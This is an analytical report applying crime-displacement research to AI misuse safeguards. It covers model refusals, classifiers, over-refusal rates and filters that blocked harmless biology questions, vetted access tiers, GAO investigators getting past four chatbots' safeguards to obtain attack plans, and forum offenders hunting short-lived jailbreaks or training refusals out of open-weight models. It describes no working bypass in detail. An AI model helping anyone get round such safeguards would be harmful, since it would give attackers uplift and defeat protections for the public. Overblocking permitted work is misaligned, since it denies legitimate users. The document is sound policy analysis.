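The percentages are also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* to the guide, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The reviewers may also have missed some displacement because, as Robert Barr and Ken Pease pointed out, displaced crime can spread so thinly over other places and offenses that it disappears into normal variation. Guerette adds that offenders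 may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

Later reviews used stronger statistics but still looked only at whether crime moved to other places. In 2011 Bowers, Guerette and three colleagues examined 44 studies of focused policing, such as crackdowns and patrols of crime hot spots. Sixteen had usable figures for the policed area, its surroundings and a comparison area. Crime fell in the policed areas, and in the surrounding areas it either fell slightly or showed no reliable change, depending on which figures the reviewers used from studies that reported several. Only five of the 16 studies randomly chose which areas received the focused policing.

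One could object that these studies looked only at the next few streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) addressed this by reviewing interventions in larger areas. It covered 43 studies, none randomized, and pooled the results of 20. Crime fell significantly where the interventions took place, and the pooled results showed no significant displacement or diffusion overall. This weakens the theory that criminals go a little farther away, but it doesn't rule out small effects in either direction or show whether offenders changed methods.

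A separate study by Bowers and other colleagues did look at method, and found that after gates closed off the alleys behind a group of houses, burglars increasingly got in through the front. The change took time to appear, so a short evaluation would have missed it. Total burglary still fell substantially, so the gates were worth having even though some burglars adapted.

Guerette attributes the general pattern to three factors: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many other opportunities are within reach. Offenders prefer places and methods they know. Only 43 percent of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Career criminals and people who need money are more likely to persist than opportunists or people acting on emotion. Guerette warns that researchers have hardly tested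 these claims directly.

The alternative also has to serve the same purpose. West Germany's helmet law cut motorcycle thefts by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand, and bicycle thefts ended the period lower than they began, although researchers had expected joyriders and people who needed a ride home to steal cars or bicycles instead. A bicycle offers no thrill, and a car may be harder to steal. Obscene callers in New Jersey didn't start phoning areas without Caller-ID either, perhaps because many of them had been calling women they knew. Similarly, a student who makes fake nudes to humiliate a particular classmate is unlikely to choose another victim, but may well look for another app.

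### The British gas case

The fall in suicides after the change in Britain's gas supply is the strongest evidence that people with a serious purpose may not switch to another method when one is blocked. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, so a wider decline probably does not explain the fall.

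According to yearly figures given to the UK Parliament, suicides by household gas fell by 1,946 between 1964 and 1973, while suicides by all other means rose by 275. Even if everyone in that rise would otherwise have used gas, switching offset only about one-seventh of the fall. Some people may also have switched to other means and survived, and counts of deaths would not include them.

Clarke and Mayhew attributed the lack of switching to the features of gas, which was available in almost every home and required no preparation. No alternative had the same combination of features, and many people found the alternatives harder to contemplate. An obstacle that only delays someone can also save that person's life, because the wish to die is often a response to a crisis such as a bereavement and may fade as the crisis passes.

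Other researchers found more switching than this account suggests. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) compared groups by age and sex and found that suicide by other means had generally increased, in some groups markedly. A later reanalysis, *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel), found that a rise in one other method had partly offset the benefit among women and younger men. Clarke acknowledges that the male suicide rate later crept up, but attributes this to a separate increase in motivation rather than delayed switching.

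Scotland fits the theory less well. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that gas suicides there fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but the total suicide rate fell by only 0.9 because increases in other methods offset about three-quarters of the drop. Either many Scots switched methods, or suicide was rising for other reasons and the change in the gas supply held it down. We can't tell which from the totals. In England and Wales, according to the same review, the rate of suicide by other methods was 28 percent higher after the change than before it, so the estimate of one-seventh depends partly on the years compared.

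The broader evidence still favors restricting access. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, combined 20 systematic reviews and found that several kinds of restriction reduce deaths. Screen doors on railway platforms, for example, reduced deaths at the stations that had them, with no sign of an increase elsewhere, though few studies checked for one. Steeg and colleagues rated the quality of 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low.

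The gas case applies to AI misuse only where the offender's situation is similar. A student who wants a fake nude of a former girlfriend may lose interest within days, so a refusal that delays him may be enough. A fraudster is more likely to look for another tool because he will still need money next month. He may also find one more easily, since an AI company can change only its own models, whereas the gas industry changed the supply to every home.

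### Takedowns online

Distance helps explain why so few street offenders move elsewhere when blocked, but it hardly matters online. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes defining an online place by its location, state and function. Two chatbots that write equally good phishing messages are close in function, wherever their servers are. An offender who moves from one to the other still has to find the second one, trust it, pay for it and learn to use it, but this may take only minutes.

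Police action against paid denial-of-service sites (booters) is the best-measured test of whether online offenders go elsewhere when blocked. For a few dollars a month, a booter floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers, who typically use booters to do things like knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Like an AI model, a booter can help people carry out attacks they lack the skill to do alone.

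*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compares weekly attack counts with the counts expected from the trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses attack records, web traffic and forum discussions to study a larger operation that began in 2022.

| Date | Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
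| April 2018 | Police take down Webstresser, a major booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seizes 15 booter sites | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Police seize 49 web domains | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seize 13 more domains | Minimal | None measured |

None of these actions reduced attacks for more than about three months. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) confirmed the pattern for December 2018 in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that one of the seized booters soon returned under a new address. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

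The most durable effect came after Hack Forums, the main place where customers found sellers, closed its booter section. The closure shut down no booters, but it scattered the trade across private chat channels. One event is weak evidence, though it suggests that making substitutes harder to find can work about as well as removing some of them.

After the 2022 operation, booter operators could move to new sites easily, but their customers had trouble following them. More than half of the seized booters were back within a median of one day, though their new sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones. Even so, total attacks recovered in about six weeks and later exceeded their earlier level in some datasets, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog. The two largest booters had survived both rounds of seizures.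 Attack counts can't show whether the old customers came back or new ones replaced them.

These customers were mostly casual offenders, who would be expected to give up, and many evidently did for a few weeks. A cheap, familiar substitute seems to be enough to bring casual offenders back or attract new ones. An AI company that bans a batch of abusive accounts should probably expect a similarly brief drop in misuse, unless its competitors act too.

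Police also tried to make the substitutes look dangerous. Before the 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, which showed a warning to displaced customers who registered. Vu and colleagues found that forum users felt less safe after the repeated operations and that some operators left the market. The operations may therefore have had a deterrent effect that weekly attack counts don't measure, though the effect was too weak to keep the counts down.

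Closing illegal markets on the dark web has even less of a lasting effect. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that the number of markets had been roughly stable since 2014 despite repeated closures. Trading recovered quickly after each closure, and the vast majority of returning users moved to another market. The police were able to exploit this predictable movement. When AlphaBay closed, many of its users moved to Hansa, a market that the Dutch police were secretly monitoring.

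The booter seizures took only about half of the active services offline, and an older comparison of car theft in West Germany and Britain suggests why partial coverage fails. In the 1960s, West Germany required steering locks on every car, and theft fell and stayed down. Britain required them only on new cars, so thieves turned to older ones, and over the years they learned to defeat the locks and taught newcomers how. Clarke suggests that the sudden change in Germany left beginners with no one to learn from. AI safeguards have so far been partial, as the locks were in Britain, because companies adopt them at different times and to different standards, and open-weight models prevent full coverage for many uses.

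### Five questions that predict switching

Before choosing a layer, a defender can ask five questions about the offenders that layer would block. The answers below are judgments about what would happen if one AI company completely blocked the misuse on its own models.

| Question | Bulk online fraud | Sexual images of real people | Software intrusion | Deliberately made pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
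| Is there a substitute? | Other models, human writers | Other apps, editing software | Other models, existing tools, hired help | Other models, published science |
| How good is it? | Nearly as good | Apps good, editing by hand slow | Good for experts, poor for beginners | Depends on the best model still available |
| Does the offender know of it? | Yes | If apps are easy to find | Experts do | Probably |
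| What does switching cost? | Very little | Little for an app, a lot by hand | Little for experts | Little for another model, a lot without one |
| How strong is the motive? | Strong | Often weak, but strong in extortion | From curiosity to state orders | Very strong |
| Likely result | Most switch | Many stop if easy apps are scarce | Beginners stop, experts switch | Most keep trying |

Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere depends on which step a layer blocks. Fraudsters can replace a chatbot in minutes, but they have a harder time replacing an account that can receive stolen money. A bank that closes such accounts should therefore cause less displacement than an AI company that blocks scam messages, although fraudsters may move to banks with weaker checks.

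For sexual images, the third question is the most important. Few students would learn to edit photographs convincingly, so whether a blocked student goes elsewhere depends almost entirely on whether they can find another app. App stores and search engines affect how easily they can find one, as Hack Forums did for booters. Someone who extorts money with such images will search harder and will also accept a different victim.

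Intruders can change targets as well as tools. A criminal gang that wants a ransom will pass over a well-defended company and attack a weaker one, so when one company patches a flaw, some of the harm may shift to others. A state-run team that wants one ministry's files has no substitute target and will probably look for another way in. If a software maker fixes the flaw for all its customers at once, the gang has fewer weak companies to move to.

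People trying to make pathogens are the least likely to give up, but they are also the group whose displacement would do the most good. Someone who abandons a pathogen for a conventional weapon may still kill people, though almost certainly far fewer than a successful epidemic would. Clarke raises a similar possibility about airport screening, which may have pushed some hijackers toward car bombs and hostage-taking, though no study has detected this. Switching to another biological agent of similar danger would not reduce the harm, so controls that cover only a short list of agents leave the most harmful substitutes available.

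## Model refusals and filters

A model that declines harmful requests stops only some of the people who make them. The estimate that a block prevents 1 − *s*/*r* of successes holds only if the block is perfect. If a safeguard stops a share *c* of the offenders who try to use the model, it prevents *c*(1 − *s*/*r*) of their successes. Suppose AI doubles an offender's chance of success and half of those who are stopped carry on by other means. A safeguard that stops 80 percent then prevents 60 percent of successes, and one that stops 10 percent prevents about 8 percent. Much of the disagreement about refusals and filters is about the size of *c*, which can be high for a bored teenager and close to zero for a trained investigator.

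### How the safeguards work

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, covers five practices. Developers can screen a model's training data or adjust the model after its initial training. They can test it before release to help decide how to release it and what safeguards it needs. Once people are using the model, developers can monitor what they do and control who has access. Refusals come from the adjustments after initial training, and filters are a form of monitoring.

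After its initial training, a model has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers then train it further toward the answers people prefer, using methods that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) groups together as safety training. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to make the preferred kind more likely. The trained model tends to decline requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training, so it can miss harmful requests that look unfamiliar and decline harmless ones that look suspicious.

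Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, so someone who gets past a refusal may receive a full answer. With an open-weight model, people can train the refusals away. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* cites this retained knowledge as a reason to filter the training data instead, so that the model never learns the material.

A filter is usually an AI system smaller than the model it checks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules that separate allowed from blocked content, create training examples from the rules, and train the filter on them. They then check that the filter catches harmful requests, lets harmless ones through, and resists attempts to bypass it.

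The filters on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 run on every request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a filter even when the user's question is harmless.

With a separate filter, an offender who gets the model to comply still has to get the answer past a second system, though this helps less if both fail on the same requests. Running another system on every request also adds to the cost. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes research that combined filters with probes, which are simple detectors that read the main model's internal activity. The combination greatly reduced the running cost and made fewer errors.

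When a filter flags requests, the company can block them or route them to a weaker model. Anthropic mostly reroutes them. In August 2026, biology questions that triggered the filter on Claude Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A student with a harmless question got a somewhat worse answer instead of none, but a would-be attacker also got an answer and lost only Fable 5's extra capability. Routing is a good compromise if the weaker model can't help much with the dangerous task. Opus 5 also has its own filters, which block some requests outright.

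### What wrongly blocked requests cost

Refusals by themselves now inconvenience most users very little, at least according to Anthropic's own tests. The company publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of these cards, gives exact rates for a late-2025 model. The summaries in Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describe the 2026 models' results in words.

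| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Handled 99.78% safely | Refused 0.23%, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), hacking-related coding tests | Refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Refused more often than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | High rate of harmless responses | Among the lowest refusal rates of recent models |
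| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent models | Rarely refused |

Even the highest of these rates, 0.23 percent, is about one harmless request in 435. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the test questions came from sensitive topics. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 show the expected tradeoff between catching harmful requests and annoying legitimate users, but Opus 5 did well on both, so the tradeoff isn't fixed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds standing safety instructions.

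Filters have caused legitimate users far more trouble. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, listed offensive hacking techniques, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning as the blocked areas, and called the safeguards "deliberately conservative". A user who posts as seconds0 put together 120 test questions and found that Fable 5 blocked textbook items, including one about which sense depends on chemistry. The block appeared as an error message, which could halt a larger automated job.

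*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, another commentary, estimated that about 5 percent of ordinary requests went to the weaker model. At that rate, about 500 of every 10,000 requests would go to the weaker model. If one request in 10,000 is a misuse, as before, at most one of those 500 would be a misuse. The filter is worthwhile only if stopping that one prevents at least 500 times as much harm as a legitimate user suffers from getting a weaker answer. Pathogens and perhaps serious intrusions meet that test more easily than scam messages do, which helps explain why the widest filters cover biology and hacking rather than fraud.

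The commentary argued that users were comparing Fable 5 with the wrong alternative, because Anthropic would not have released the model without the filters. Users would then have had the weaker model all the time instead of 5 percent of the time. Anthropic gives a similar reason, estimating that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a fair reply to a programmer who occasionally triggers a filter, but it is less helpful to a biologist who wanted the new model mainly for the requests that were blocked.

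Wide filters can also be temporary. In August, Anthropic reported that about 85 percent fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model after it rewrote the rules with outside experts' advice and retrained the filter. Most of the improvement was in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

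Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It widened the margin for hacking in September because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, but it still let users search source code for flaws, which defenders need to do. Anthropic says the new filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

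Filters also hinder outside researchers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had trouble measuring Claude Fable 5 because the filters blocked some test questions or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators counted those answers and others tried to exclude them, so their scores measured different things.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested whether these safeguards would stop someone planning an attack. Its investigators chose the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped them choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

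GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that safeguards on all four platforms denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them every time. Each platform produced a plan with specific targets and methods in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. According to GAO, none of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

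The investigators succeeded four times out of four, which is hard to attribute to luck. This is strong evidence that in spring 2026 a persistent person could get help planning an attack from any of the leading platforms. The help also saves time, which counts as uplift even though a library might contain the same facts.

The tests are weaker evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevent. The investigators were working on an assignment and had no reason to fear arrest, so denials and suspensions that might frighten off an offender only delayed them. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The scenarios also didn't include biology, where Anthropic's filters are widest. The tests covered only the planning of an attack, not obtaining materials or avoiding the police.

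### The Cambridge study of cybercrime forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, studied the people whom the GAO tests left out. They searched the centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words, and kept the discussions that began after October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. This gave them 97,895 threads up to December 2025. A later sample extended the period to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads.

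The researchers used software to group the threads by topic, and two of them then read about 3,200 threads closely. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions. For the 2026 update, the researchers read 575 threads. They chose some at random, some by topic and some with an AI model that searched for discussions of AI-assisted coding. Combining the methods was important. About 80 percent of the threads the AI model selected were relevant, but on their own they would have been misleading because they left out more common uses of AI that the researchers had not thought to ask about.

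The threads show safeguards becoming more of an obstacle over time. Forum members shared successful ways around them in 2023 and much of 2024. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some turned to models that run offline on their own computers, where an old method keeps working because no company updates the model. These models were generally slower and much less useful, and they needed expensive hardware. In the first half of 2026 members were still looking for ways past the safeguards of commercial models, but the methods had become more elaborate.

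Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. They admit that this conclusion is unexpected in a paper so critical of the AI industry. They compare safeguards to repeated police action against illegal services, which makes the services more expensive and less reliable but never eliminates them. A method of bypassing safeguards that fails after a few days may be enough for one offense, but an offender can't easily build a business on it.

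The move to offline models is mostly benign displacement, but it means the companies can no longer see what offenders are doing. Offline models also keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Inexperience may also explain the beginners' lack of success. Many of them got little out of AI even when it complied with their requests, because they didn't know enough to correct its mistakes, and ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. Forum members were also unimpressed by purpose-built criminal models, like those whom Dupont and colleagues studied. If AI adds little to beginners' abilities, safeguards prevent offenses only by those who give up when blocked, however much the others complain. The study has no group of beginners with unrestricted access to a leading model, so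 it can't separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of inexperience.

Safeguards also did little to limit the help that offenders used most. Skilled members widely adopted Claude for coding from January 2026, mainly for ordinary programming that any business might need. Such requests give no grounds for refusal, and a filter that blocked them would also block most software developers.

The forums are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about closed groups or state-run teams. As in the earlier forum studies, successful offenders may have kept quiet, and some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have created a market in tools and guides, as earlier ones did, and that they found almost none. This argument is reasonable for techniques that people can sell, but weaker for techniques that a small group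 profits from keeping secret.

### How both findings can be true

The GAO measured whether someone who keeps trying can succeed, while the Cambridge researchers looked for signs of how many people think it's worth continuing. A safeguard can discourage many people from continuing even if those who persist can get past it.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The figure appears next to results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so it is only a rough guide to ordinary misuse. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, and *p* is about 7 percent. The chance of succeeding at least once is then about 13 percent with two attempts and about 95 percent with 43.

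Suppose that 1,000 people want help with a crime. Nine hundred give up after two attempts, and the other hundred try 43 times. About 117 of the casual offenders and 95 of the determined ones get through, so the safeguard stops 79 percent of the total. An investigator who tested it for a day would almost certainly get through and correctly report that it can be beaten, while a researcher reading the offenders' forum would find hundreds of frustrated people and correctly report that it stops many of them.

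How much harm the safeguard prevents depends on which of these people would have committed the crime. If all 1,000 were equally dangerous, stopping 79 percent of them would be a large gain, minus any harm the stopped offenders cause by other means. If only the determined hundred were capable of the crime, the safeguard would stop just 5 percent of the capable offenders. The GAO's kind of test is therefore the better guide for a pathogen, where a single success could be catastrophic, while the number of people who give up matters more for common offenses.

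Real attempts aren't independent. Offenders learn from failures, which improves their later chances, and beginners probably do worse than the sophisticated attackers in the tests. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the offender and close the account, so a safeguard that delays someone for 12 hours is worth much more if somebody is monitoring the account during that time.

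There is some evidence that companies notice attempts at misuse. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described several attempts to use its models for worrying biological research. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in each case and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. David Stiefel, who wrote the article, found this encouraging. But a company can report only the attempts it detects, so the report doesn't show what share of attempts Anthropic caught. Stiefel also notes that it is hard to tell harmful biological research from beneficial work.

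### The Grok images

In early 2026, an update to Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, made misuse easier by letting users make sexual images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues describe the image generator as openly promoted for sexual content with very few restrictions. People used it to make sexualized and violent images, and the outcry included calls to ban X. By January, the *Financial Times*, which the study cites, had reported that Elon Musk had given in to pressure over the images.

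The episode works as a natural experiment because the demand for such images existed before the update. In spring 2023 a seller on one of the forums offered to make a nude image of any woman for $1, or 90 images for $75. Customers had to find the seller, trust him and pay him. Grok's users needed no technical skill, only an account on a popular service. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model that takes effort to misuse does much less harm overall than one that lets any untrained user make such images in large numbers.

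They also suggest tracking sellers' prices to measure how well safeguards work. If mainstream models refuse reliably, sellers should be able to charge more. The idea is attractive because forum prices are public, but the 1-dollar price is hard to interpret by itself. In 2023 image models were also worse and less widely available, so customers might have paid for the service even if no model had refused.

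The Grok episode has two weaknesses as an experiment. First, several conditions changed together. The company loosened the restrictions, promoted the result and put the tool on a network where users already had an audience, which removed two obstacles from the script. Some of the harm therefore came from easy sharing and from the company's apparent approval, which gave users an excuse. Second, Hughes and colleagues give no counts of images before the update, during it and after the company's retreat. The episode supports the view that easy access increases this offense, but without these counts it can't show how much of the increase a refusal would have prevented or how many users moved to other apps afterward.

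### Which offenders this layer stops

Refusals and filters help most against sexual images of real people, because making these images depends heavily on the tool and many offenders are casual. Requests to undress a person in a photograph also have few legitimate uses, so blocking them has little effect on other users. Refusals and filters fail against people who pay a specialist or run an altered model themselves, and when a large company chooses not to use them, as with Grok.

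Model refusals and filters mainly slow down beginners who attempt software intrusion. Experienced intruders can divide their work into ordinary programming tasks, and the most capable have the resources to keep trying. Defenders make many of the same requests as intruders, so a broad filter also harms security by blocking defensive work.

Refusals are least suited to stopping bulk fraud, since even a weaker model can write a good enough scam message. The Cambridge study found that AI was already helping people run romance scams and networks of fake social media accounts, despite the safeguards. A refusal may still stop the occasional beginner, but to prevent much more fraud, an AI company would have to block a great deal of honest business writing.

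When someone tries to use a model to develop a pathogen, refusals and filters stop curious or careless users, who were unlikely to succeed anyway. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programs. A filter won't make a state abandon such a program. Broad filters are still justified because Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere, so even a determined offender has no equally good substitute. This will hold only until another developer releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

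## Access controls and the open-weight alternative

A filter screens requests by their content, but a hospital's security team and a gang attacking the hospital may ask a model the same question about the same system. Access controls add information about who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists user verification, tiered access and staged release among these controls in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

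A company can check who uses its model only while the model runs on servers that the company or its partners control. Someone who fails the check, or doesn't want to take it, can download an open-weight model instead. How much harm access controls prevent therefore depends heavily on how much worse the downloaded model is.

### The choices, from open sign-up to restricted release

Under open sign-up, a user can start work after giving an email address and perhaps a payment card. This barely inconveniences honest users, but it also stops almost nobody. Bans are weak too, because a banned offender can open another account in minutes.

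An identity check typically asks for a government document and sometimes a live selfie. It takes only a few minutes, so it mainly reduces anonymity. An offender must either act under his own name or obtain someone else's identity. The check should work best on people with something to lose, such as a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate, and worst on professional criminals who already deal in stolen documents. Honest users have to trust the company with copies of their documents, and people without the right documents lose access.

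A company can reduce that burden by checking only suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. Accounts that fail the check lose access.

Tiers for vetted users go further by requiring applicants to say what they do for a living. An offender then needs a believable professional history, which takes far more effort to fake than a single document. This also puts a greater burden on honest users, especially newcomers who have no history to show.

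In a restricted release, the company gives a model only to organizations it has chosen. The other controls mostly discourage offenders, but this one tries to keep the model from them altogether, which also keeps it from almost every legitimate user.

Companies combine these controls with account monitoring. Staff and software look for signs of abuse, and the company closes accounts, warns other companies or informs the police. Identity checks depend on monitoring for much of their effect, because having a name on file deters people only if someone might look at what they are doing. But monitoring requires the company to keep records of conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

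The table gives rough judgments of what each control changes for an offender and what it costs everyone else.

| Control | Effort | Risk | Anonymity | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Almost none | Low | Largely intact | Almost none |
| Identity check | Some | Higher | Gone, unless the identity is stolen | Copies of documents, exclusion of people without them |
| Vetted tiers | High | Higher | Gone, unless the account is stolen | Paperwork, delay, exclusion of newcomers |
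| Restricted release | Very high | Higher | Gone, unless the account is stolen | Nearly everyone goes without |
| Monitoring and bans | Low, if a new account is easy to open | Higher, if detection works | Reduced | Stored conversations, mistaken bans |

In principle, a company could grant access by subject. A filter would sort each answer into a category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only to users whose verified credentials covered that category. A virologist could then get help with viruses but not with hacking. This would allow some of the biology research that Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 blocked, if someone could verify the credentials reliably.

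### Vetted access for security work

Vetted access has developed furthest in hacking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two special tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Studying malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Identity or business check; decision in about two days |
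| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attempts to break into systems | Proof of relevant work, background checks, up to 75 users; two weeks or longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
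| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, models specialized for security | Stronger verification; separate approval for the newest specialized model |

Both companies keep some safeguards for approved users. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. It also warns that its safeguards will still block some permitted work. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling their access or passing it on.

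These terms leave out many honest people. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm without the usual accreditations for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Individuals can't apply for the stronger tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's program isn't available in every region, and according to its troubleshooting guide, support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. OpenAI also removed access from some individual users after finding a fault in its verification process, and invited them to reapply without promising to restore their previous access.

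The privacy risk is also greater for security firms than for most customers. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data, with some exemptions for internal use. A security team's conversations may describe unfixed weaknesses, so the stored records would be valuable to an intruder.

OpenAI recovers some of the use lost to access controls by working through intermediaries. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how consultancies and security companies use the restricted models on behalf of customers, who get the findings but no direct access. This reaches many more organizations without adding many account holders, though volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to hire a firm like Accenture.

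Vetting people by their professional credentials can't fully separate defenders from offenders, because the two groups overlap. One extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies he was also extorting. Two members of a Chinese-speaking intrusion group were computing students, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. People like these could plausibly have some of the evidence a vetting team asks for. Background checks can still make them easier to trace, but only monitoring would show how they use their access.

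### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic took the most restrictive option and decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give access instead to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

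OpenAI chose to open its own security models to a wider group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after they passed its checks.

Glasswing has since grown and changed form:

- In May, Anthropic let partners share what they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported.
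- In June, it invited about 150 more organizations, including power, water and healthcare companies.
- On June 9, it released the next model in two versions. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* explains that the public got Claude Fable 5, while vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of its safeguards.
- In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access and another $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.
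- In October, existing members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

The current model in the series is still available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens (units of text) that users send the model, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. At that price, getting approved is a bigger obstacle than money for many would-be users.

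The reported results are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic said in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with a public Claude model two versions earlier. But open-source projects had fixed only 75 (14 percent) of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said this was partly because it was still early and partly because maintainers were overworked, and some had asked it to slow down.

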